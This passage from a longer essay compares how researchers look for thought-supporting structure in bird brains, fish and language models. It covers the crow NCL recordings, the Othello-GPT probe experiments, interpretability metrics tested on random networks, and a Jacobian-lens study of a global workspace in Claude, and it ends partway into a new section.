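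Mutant mice are also evidence against a special role for layers. In the "reeler" mouse, the cells that normally form layers in the cortex are disordered, but researchers have found only subtle defects in how these mice process sensory information.

### Recording from crows

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, recorded single neurons in the NCL of two carrion crows during a task that researchers had already used with monkeys. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, describes its steps:

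1. A grey square appeared on a screen in half of the trials. It was sometimes so faint that the crow noticed it only about half the time.
2. The crow waited 2.5 seconds.
3. A red or blue signal appeared. If the crow had seen a square, it had to respond to red but not to blue. If it had seen none, it had to do the opposite.

Because the crow did not know which colour was coming, it could not prepare a movement during the wait. It had to remember whether it had seen a square.

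Of the 488 neurons recorded, 262 responded selectively during the task. Some fired when the square appeared, and their activity varied with its brightness. Others fired mainly during the wait, and their activity predicted what the crow would report, even when the crow mistakenly reported a square that had not been there.

Nieder and colleagues regard this as a sign of consciousness. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, Gutfreund (2024) objects that the crows were deciding whether a square had been present, which an animal might do without felt experience. He also points out that similar recordings in other species did not lead to claims of consciousness.

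His objection matters much less to the question of thought. Something in the crow's brain had to keep track of whether there had been a square, separately from any movement, and guide a later choice according to a rule. The neurons active during the wait are good candidates. Two crows are a small sample, but one clear case would be enough to show that such a state can exist without a layered cortex.

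### One invention or two?

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Stacho and colleagues suggest that this ancestor may already have had a simple version of the sensory circuit, but they do not rule out that birds and mammals evolved it separately. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 compared how the cells of the pallium develop or which genes they use.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked neurons as they formed in chick embryos and compared chicks with mice and geckos. In one of the chick's main sensory circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before those that receive these signals. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues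 conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to work in similar ways. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

The other two papers report more similarities between birds and mammals. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down the activity of other cells. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* finds that the genetic switches in these neurons are very similar across species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues agree about the inhibitory neurons, but base their case for separate evolution mainly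 on the excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the circuit.

Separate evolution would make birds more useful in a search for the structures that thought requires. When two species inherit a feature from the same ancestor, both may have it whether or not it matters. Wings that evolved separately in birds and bats are better evidence of what flight needs than the wings of two kinds of bat. If the 2025 result holds up, the arrangement shared by bird and mammal circuits probably exists because it is useful. But that arrangement processes what an animal senses, and it may not be what makes planning possible.

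### Did behaviour overrule anatomy?

One could conclude from this history that behaviour is the final test of intelligence. Güntürkün, who took part in the fibre study, says in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *The surprising organisation of avian brains* (2020) that birds' abilities were a reason to suspect more organisation in their brains than anyone had seen. If his team had found no further organisation, it is hard to imagine anyone withdrawing the claim that crows are intelligent. The circularity objection is most convincing here, because researchers used behaviour to choose which brains to re-examine, and nothing they found in those brains was likely to change their view that the animals were intelligent.

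However, the chemical studies that undermined Edinger's names began decades before Betty bent her wire. Their finding that most of the bird cerebrum is not striatum did not depend on crows being intelligent.

Behaviour does not provide a neutral standard either. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, researchers gave eight ravens a set of tests designed for primates. The ravens did about as well as adult apes on tasks involving quantities and causes, but less well on spatial tasks. It is hard to know whether that is a weakness in ravens or in tests designed for animals with hands. Gilestro similarly argues that fish may look unintelligent because people rarely test their strengths, such as remembering places in three dimensions.

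The history can also be seen as a continuing search for a structure, which researchers described more and more abstractly. Edinger looked for layers, while later anatomists looked for regions with the right connections, and then for repeated circuits. Güntürkün now emphasises the organisation of the whole network, in which many specialised areas communicate through a core of well-connected hubs. The bird pallium has such a core, and the NCL is its largest hub. This description fits monkeys and crows equally well, so it avoids the chauvinism of requiring six layers.

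Some of these descriptions also led to predictions that could have failed. Birds might have had no more neurons than their brain size suggested, and the NCL might have had no neurons that tracked a crow's report. So the search did more than list features that intelligent animals were already known to have.

But a more abstract description may include too much. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also has a network in which a few steps connect almost any two cells. Güntürkün accepts similar breadth for consciousness, suggesting that its most basic form might be a mundane ability to keep track of what matters at the moment, which some invertebrates could share. Anyone who wants a mark of planning would have to add a feature that crows have and worms lack.

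None of these studies used a bird's brain to correct a judgement about its behaviour, as people used thermometers to correct judgements made by touch. To try this, researchers could choose species whose abilities nobody has tested and predict from their neuron counts and connections which ones can plan. If a bird predicted to plan failed a standard test but passed one better suited to its body and habits, researchers would have used its anatomy to find a fault in the first test.

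### Fish and the missing cortex

The argument from a missing cortex still appears in the dispute over whether fish feel pain. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key argues that pain in humans depends on the cortex and the way its layers and columns process signals. Fish have no comparable structure, so he concludes that they cannot feel pain.

His critics reply that birds show how risky it is to infer that an animal lacks an ability because its brain lacks a particular layout. This is a good objection to treating layers as necessary in themselves, but it does not show that a fish's brain does the same work in another way. Anatomists once thought that the fish pallium served only smell. Jarvis and colleagues say that smell takes up only a limited part of it, and that fish also have a hippocampus, used for memory and navigation. These findings discredit the old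 picture of the fish brain, but they do not establish that any part of that brain produces pain.

Critics of Key also cite behaviour. When researchers injected acid into the lips of trout, the fish rocked from side to side, rubbed their lips on the gravel and took longer to start eating again. Morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. These responses are more complicated than a flinch, but sceptics reply that an animal could react to an injury this way without feeling anything.

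The evidence from birds was easier to interpret because a jay that stores food where food will be short tomorrow is doing much of what people mean by planning, whereas rubbing a sore lip is at most a sign of pain. Gutfreund thinks no experiment can close this gap between behaviour and feeling. He calls it circular to use people's reports of their own feelings to conclude that an animal that responds as they do feels something too. Others are less pessimistic, and he notes that a group of scientists and philosophers endorsed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes conscious experience as plausible in all vertebrates, including fish.

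Gutfreund's doubt also weakens Key's argument. If resemblance to humans cannot show that an animal has feelings, a lack of resemblance cannot easily show that it has none. Damage to the human cortex can reveal what pain depends on in people, but Key needs another reason to think that no other arrangement of neurons could produce pain.

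## Do searches inside AI systems find only what they were set to find?

Neuroscientists who study crows cannot first test their methods on a brain that is already fully understood. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried some of the field's standard methods on the 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I computer and early Atari games. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record every switch at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour.

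Brain researchers often infer what a region does from what an animal can't do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, by leaving each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, damage stopped two games, for 186 it stopped just one, and for the rest it made no difference. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong or any other single game. Each does a small job in some general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and a game fails if it needs that job. In an animal, though, a part whose loss abolishes a single behaviour looks like the source of that behaviour.

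Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. Regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, one pattern matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them did little to explain how the chip computes.

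None of the methods led to the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from registers to a unit that adds them. Jonas and Kording say that a better theory would have been the most obvious help, because someone who knew that such chips contain adders could have looked for one. They also think the right hypothesis would be reasonably easy to test once somebody had thought of it. Their experiment was limited because the chip only started up games. Damaging transistors might have revealed much more if they could have made the chip repeat a single sum.

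### What a probe can show

Researchers who study a neural network have as much access to its inside as Jonas and Kording had to their chip. To find out whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information, they often use a probe, the small classifier described earlier. It works like this:

1. They run the network on many inputs and record its activations at one layer, or stage of processing.
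2. They label each recording with the fact they are interested in, such as whether a text is about the past.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
4. They test it on recordings that they kept out of the training.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A non-linear probe has an extra stage in the middle, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

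If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but that information may have no effect on what the network does, just as the meaning of a soprano's words has no effect on the glass her voice shatters. The probe may also compute the information itself. Neel Nanda gives an extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. If a network only recorded the moves in a board game, a powerful enough probe could use them to work out the position of the pieces. The researchers might then credit the network with a calculation that only the probe had carried out.

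Researchers also have to choose the labels in the second step, so a probe can only test for what they thought to label. A series of experiments on the board game Othello shows how much this choice matters.

### A network with a board inside it

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that had processed only lists of Othello moves would form some representation of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore affect squares some distance away, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

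Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of Othello by choosing legal moves at random. They trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, to predict the next move. It processed each game like a sentence, with one "word" for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training.

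The network could have done this by looking up stored games, like Block's string-searching machine. To test that, Li and colleagues trained a copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have relied on memorising whole games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 per cent that similar probes got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network, compared with 25.4 per cent on the untrained one. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, so this comparison helps to rule out that the probe was itself computing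 the board from the moves.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the board by making a causal intervention, which means deliberately changing an inner state to see how behaviour changes. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. If it relied on this representation, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. In 1,000 tests, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests, in which the altered board could never occur in a real game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

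These results are much better evidence than the probe's accuracy. The training data could not have included the impossible boards, yet the network's predictions changed as we would expect if it used the board to choose moves.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda suspected that they had used unnecessarily powerful tools. He examined individual units in the network and found one that behaved strangely. On odd-numbered moves it seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed.

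This pattern, which is puzzling in terms of colour, becomes simple when discs are labelled "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's). The network predicts moves for both players, and black's legal moves would be legal for white if every disc changed colour. It therefore makes sense for the network to represent discs this way and treat both players the same.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to recognise these categories, and the probes were almost perfect. They also repeated the earlier tests, with somewhat different results but the same overall pattern:

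| Probe | Categories | Lowest error rate, Li and colleagues | Lowest error rate, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A little arithmetic explains why the choice of categories matters so much. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the current player is white. The disc is black whenever $m$ and $t$ are equal, and white whenever they differ. A linear probe that worked from these two numbers could only compute a weighted sum,

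$$am + bt + c.$$

The sums are $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$ for the two kinds of black disc, and $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$ for the two kinds of white disc. Both pairs average $c$, so no choice of weights can give both kinds of black disc a higher sum than both kinds of white disc. A non-linear probe can tell black discs from white by comparing $m$ with $t$, and Nanda thinks the earlier probes had learnt to do this.

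The new categories also made it simpler to change the board. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed pattern to the activations to push a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". The network averaged 0.10 prediction errors when they changed a disc's owner, about the same as with the earlier method, and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Li and colleagues looked for a board and found one, but their first description of it was wrong. Nanda and colleagues cite this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They add that there may be no single natural way to describe a feature. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

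The search still did more than reflect what people expected. The linear probe for black and white could fail, and it did. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing some calculation on top of a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. An experiment settled the disagreement.

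The finding also holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello moves. They report that an unsupervised method, which does not learn from labelled examples, recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They also found that the models had learnt very similar features.

### Good predictions without the rules

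When a network tracks the state of a game, people often say it has a world model, an inner model of whatever produced its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a world model without looking inside the network. It compares a network with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who could predict where planets would be but could not explain why. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same predictions and also applied to new problems. A network that has learnt something like Newton's laws should easily learn other tasks that depend on them.

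Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems, until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to say how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. The correct answer is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's answers were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and it found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores distance altogether. A comparison system that could use the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

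The network may still have been good at its original task. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry is enough to predict that. Failing to find Newton's law also does not rule out some other general principle that physicists have never thought of, but a network that relied on one such principle would probably not have behaved as if gravity worked differently in each sample.

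Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way. They invented small tasks in which every possible board has a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a network on a few examples from each task and then looked at how it labelled other games. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that learns in terms of boards should give those lists the same label. It should also be able to give different boards different labels. Let $b(x)$ be the board after a list of moves $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the label that the network predicts. The two measures are

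$$R = \Pr[f(x)=f(x') \mid b(x)=b(x')],$$

$$D = 1-\Pr[f(x)=f(x') \mid b(x)\neq b(x')].$$

Vafa and colleagues report the scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT, first trained to predict moves in Othello games, scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A network of that type without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage on either measure.

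The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained one type of network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

These results do not necessarily contradict the near-perfect probes, because the experiments test different things. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses its internal board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the board also guides what a network learns next, and apparently it does not, or not much. Someone who requires a world model to be useful for many purposes should give more weight to the second result. For example, a person who learns the rules of Othello can say which player has more discs without practising that separately.

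### Readable features in random networks

One way to avoid asking the wrong question is to derive the categories from the network's own activity. Many researchers try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each set of the first network's activations by switching on only a few of its own units. They hope each unit will stand for something recognisable, such as a legal term or a mention of a city, although nobody has told the autoencoder what to look for.

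There are usually far too many units for people to examine, so researchers have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a unit is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about cooking". A language model then uses the explanation to predict which words in other passages will activate the unit. If the predictions are accurate, the unit gets a high interpretability score.

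Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high interpretability score shows that a network has learnt anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on versions of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger networks.

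Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control test, which kept the trained weights but replaced the input for each word with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred. This suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a unit that responds to "dog" and a language model can describe it correctly, though the description concerns the input text rather than anything the network learnt.

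Readable features are poor evidence of learning if they are about as common in untrained networks as in trained ones. But Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing worthwhile. In the trained networks, units from later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, which may mean that they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most units responded to only one word or a few, even in later layers. The usual scores did not show this difference because they measure only how well a description fits.

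### A match for any algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers propose a complete step-by-step algorithm that they think a network follows, rather than looking for single features. To test it, they need to map each step to activations in the network. They can then change the activations for one step and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted because, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm.

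A small example gives the idea. Suppose a network receives the positions of three switches and reports whether an odd number of them are on. A researcher thinks it first compares switches 1 and 2, gets the intermediate result "same" or "different", and then combines this with switch 3. There are only eight possible inputs, and each produces its own pattern of activations. The researcher can then build her map as follows:

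1. She lists the eight patterns and the input that produced each one.
2. Next to each pattern, she writes "same" or "different", according to the first two switches.
3. To change the intermediate result, she finds a pattern with the opposite entry and the same position for switch 3, and puts it into the network.
4. The network gives the right answer for the input that belongs to that pattern, which is exactly what her hypothesis predicts.

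A colleague who thinks the network starts with switches 2 and 3 can write a different list, and his hypothesis will also pass. Both hypotheses would pass even if the network had only stored the eight answers and never compared any switches. The researchers compared the switches themselves when they wrote their lists, much as Block's programmers had thought of every reply before the conversation began.

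To make the test informative again, researchers have to limit what the map can do. Most allow only linear maps, so each step of the algorithm must appear as a weighted sum of activations. Even a linear map can fit too easily if there are few cases. With hundreds of activations and only eight inputs, some set of weights will fit almost any list of values. There must be far more cases than adjustable weights, and some cases must be kept out of the fitting. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had 512 activations at each layer and training data from millions of games. A linear probe could fail under those conditions, so its failure with black and white was informative.

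But limiting a probe's complexity also assumes something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues point out that once researchers give up the linear limit, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for greater accuracy. They may miss a structure stored in an unfamiliar form if they allow too little, or find any structure they like if they allow too much. These are much the same errors as chauvinism and liberalism in theories of mind, except that a researcher can make either one by changing the settings of her probe.

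### Tests that a wrong idea would fail

Researchers can reduce the risk of finding only their own assumptions by comparing each result with a baseline that should score worse. Li and colleagues did this when they ran their probes on an untrained network, and Heap and colleagues want such comparisons to be routine. Another safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label, so "dog" might be 3 and "cat" 7. There is no reason to expect the network to represent these labels. If a probe learns them as easily as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

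An intervention is more convincing when rival explanations predict different results. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents such a test for global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes use widely available information. The test uses a small language model built so that separate modules can communicate only through a shared channel. One module has a record of who is holding each object, and another has a record of where each person is. The model needs both records to say where an object, such as a football, is.

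If the model answers correctly, and stops doing so when the researchers close the channel, the channel clearly matters. But the first module might send a person's name, which the second module looks up, or it might send the final answer for the second module to repeat. He and Wu separate these possibilities with two stories. In the first, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. While the model is processing the first story, they replace the message in the channel with the message from the second. The model should then answer:

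- "room" if the second module ignores the message;
- "kitchen" if it repeats an answer that the message already contains; and
- "hospital" if it takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own records.

In 97 per cent of such tests, the model gave the answer expected if it were looking up the name. Without the swap, it gave that answer 0.4 per cent of the time. He and Wu also tried the test on small networks they had built to work in one way or the other, and it correctly identified which way they worked in all 4,096 cases. Jonas and Kording had asked neuroscientists to check their methods like this, on systems people already understand.

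The test can still only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of. A surprising answer, such as a place in neither story, would have shown that these explanations were missing something. But if some other process also led to "hospital", this test alone would not reveal it.

### Who supplies the labels?

Sparse autoencoders can find patterns that nobody named beforehand, but a person or a language model still has to say what each pattern means. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that this makes it easy to mistake the explainer's ideas for the model's own. Researchers make a huge network understandable by reducing it to a few readable parts, such as features and circuits, and they often describe those parts using their own concepts.

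This is a reasonable warning, but it applies to some labels more than others. "Mine" and "yours" are also human words, but Nanda and colleagues used them to predict exactly which moves the network would choose after a change to its activations. A label that someone attaches to a unit after reading a few passages has not been tested this way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard for explanations. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which computations a trained network carries out. They say that an explanation in this field must be open to refutation, and that matching the network's outputs is not enough. Each step should also closely match the activations at the corresponding stage of the network. Psychologism draws the same distinction between a system's outputs and the processing that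 produces them. But researchers need a map to compare a step with a set of activations, so Sutter and colleagues' result applies here too, and the standard becomes less demanding as the limits on that map are loosened.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks acquire when they learn to handle new cases. If people can't understand some of those procedures, researchers may find only the parts that resemble ideas they already have.

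Searches can at least sometimes reveal that something has been missed. If Othello-GPT always used its internal representation of the board to work out the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game the moves often appeared first. Altering the board representation at that stage still changed the network's predictions, so the network was still using it. The researchers suggest that the network also uses a shortcut when few squares are empty, perhaps checking which empty squares have the right neighbours, but they did not identify it.

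## Can a structure picked out by one sign of mind be tested by others?

Researchers who looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT knew the rules of Othello, so they could work out where every disc should be after any list of moves. Nobody has such rules for thinking, but researchers can pick out a structure by one sign of mind and then test whether it shows others. Finding several independent signs together supports the idea that the structure matters. The extra tests add little if they measure the same sign in different ways.

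Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried this with Claude, the family of language models that their company, Anthropic, makes. They took their list of signs from global workspace theory, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain.

### A theory that relies on what people say

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processes that work at the same time and mostly separately. They recognise faces, work out grammar and keep the body upright without people being aware of them. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. A driver who consciously notices a red light can brake, mention the light to a passenger or remember it an hour later.

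In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the evidence. They worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux on a version of the theory in which neurons with long fibres connect distant parts of the brain. In some experiments, people are repeatedly shown the same picture, so faint or brief that they only sometimes notice it. When they notice it, brain activity surges about a quarter of a second later and spreads widely; otherwise, a small wave of activity quickly dies away. Neuroscientists call this all-or-none entry into the workspace "ignition". The workspace also holds very little at once, so people concentrating on one thing may fail to see a person dressed as a gorilla.

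Researchers have usually tested whether someone was conscious of a picture by asking them. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, discuss this method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They were among the experts Anthropic invited to comment on its study. They recall that Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in 1995. Information is access conscious if a person can freely use it to reason, act and speak. An experience is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to have it. Block warned that experiments that depend on people's reports may measure access consciousness but miss phenomenal consciousness.

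Gurnee and colleagues studied only access and take no position on felt experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything. This matters less for the question of thought, because a system that can hold on to a result, use it for different purposes and report it is doing much of what people mean by reasoning, even if it feels nothing.

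In 2023 Butlin, Long and other researchers had turned several theories of consciousness into a list of indicators, which are features that a conscious system should have if a given theory is right. With such a list, people can assess an AI system before they agree on a theory. For global workspace theory, Butlin and colleagues now give four conditions:

- several specialised modules work in parallel;
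- they share a workspace of limited capacity, so some information has to be selected;
- whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules; and
- what enters next depends partly on what is already there.

Earlier researchers had mostly assessed whether an AI system's design could meet conditions like these. Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar properties in trained networks whose designers had not built in a workspace.

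### Reading words from the middle of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of activations, which a series of layers then changes. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, $W_U$, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores determine how likely the model is to produce each token next. It is less obvious how to interpret the activations in the middle layers.

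Gurnee and colleagues asked which patterns of activation in the middle layers tend to make the model say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the activations at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over positions and over a thousand prompts.

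To read a set of activations, they then computed

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ estimates the activations' usual effect on the last layer. The remaining steps rescale the result, score every token and turn the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output for reasons specific to one prompt. In a question about opposites, a pattern that represents "hot" might make the model output "cold". Over a thousand varied prompts, such effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the words the pattern generally promotes.

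The lens gives each token its own pattern at each layer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for combinations of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer. The interesting readings come from the middle layers, because the lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third and the word the model is about to produce in the last few.

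The lens can only name things that have their own token. A model may well have a single representation of a sheepdog, but the lens will miss it if the vocabulary splits the word into two tokens.

### Five signs in order of independence

Gurnee and colleagues chose their patterns for one property, readiness for report. They then tested the patterns for four others that researchers associate with conscious access: deliberate control, flexible reuse, use in reasoning and selectivity. A language model can only act by producing words, so all these tests involve words at some point. The tests differ in how much of the result might follow just from how the researchers chose the patterns.

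**Report** is the least independent, because it is almost the same as the property the researchers selected for. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they removed the "soccer" pattern and added an equal amount of the "rugby" pattern, the model answered "rugby". This confirms that the lens works as intended, but it is unsurprising, because they chose the patterns for their effect on words.

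In a related experiment with a less predictable result, the researchers told the model that someone might have put a thought into its activations, and added the "lightning" pattern while it was processing this message. The model mentioned lightning only when it reported what the thought was, so the pattern was not just making it say the word.

**Deliberate control** is somewhat more independent. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange" during the copying. Without the instruction, the concepts they tested almost never appeared. But merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the appearance of "orange" may show little more than that words in a prompt call up related words. The researchers got better evidence by having the model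 work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The prompt contained neither number, so the model must have calculated them.

**Flexible reuse** means that many different processes can use the same pattern. The researchers asked the model for the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same change from the "France" pattern to the "China" pattern each time. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such changes made the expected new answer the model's first choice. Doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101.

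Changes to number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may have found the wrong patterns for them. Only the first would be a real exception to the theory, because the second would be a fault in the lens. If researchers could always blame the lens, no failure would count against the theory, so they need another way to find out where the model handles small numbers.

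The successes also have a simpler possible explanation. Neel Nanda, who worked on Othello-GPT and wrote one of the invited commentaries, points out that a model might represent Paris as something like general Frenchness plus "capital city". Changing "France" to "China" would then push the model towards everything Chinese, and a question about the capital would narrow that to Beijing. No process would need to look up a country and find its capital.

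**Use in reasoning** is harder to explain this way. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, similar changes produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

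Changing the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than changing the number directly, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the "spider" pattern simply contained a little of the pattern for "8", both changes should have worked at the same depth.

In another example, the model was writing a poem whose first line ended in "night". It had apparently planned to end the second line with "fight", and it wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers changed the planned word to "light", it wrote "morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

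In two of their experiments, the researchers also found representations of concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and then swapped one concept for another using only one of the parts. The J-space part contained only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variation, but it had most of the effect:

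| Task | Success means the new answer is | J-space part swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you thought of | among the top five | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | the top answer | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The figures for two-step questions are more informative because the representations were not chosen with the lens and the answer was not the name of the changed concept. The last column suggests that even the remainder worked mostly by altering the J-space later on.

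Selectivity is the most independent of the five, because here the theory predicts that changing a pattern will sometimes make no difference, and the way the patterns were chosen does not ensure that result.

### Spanish, French and the length of a line

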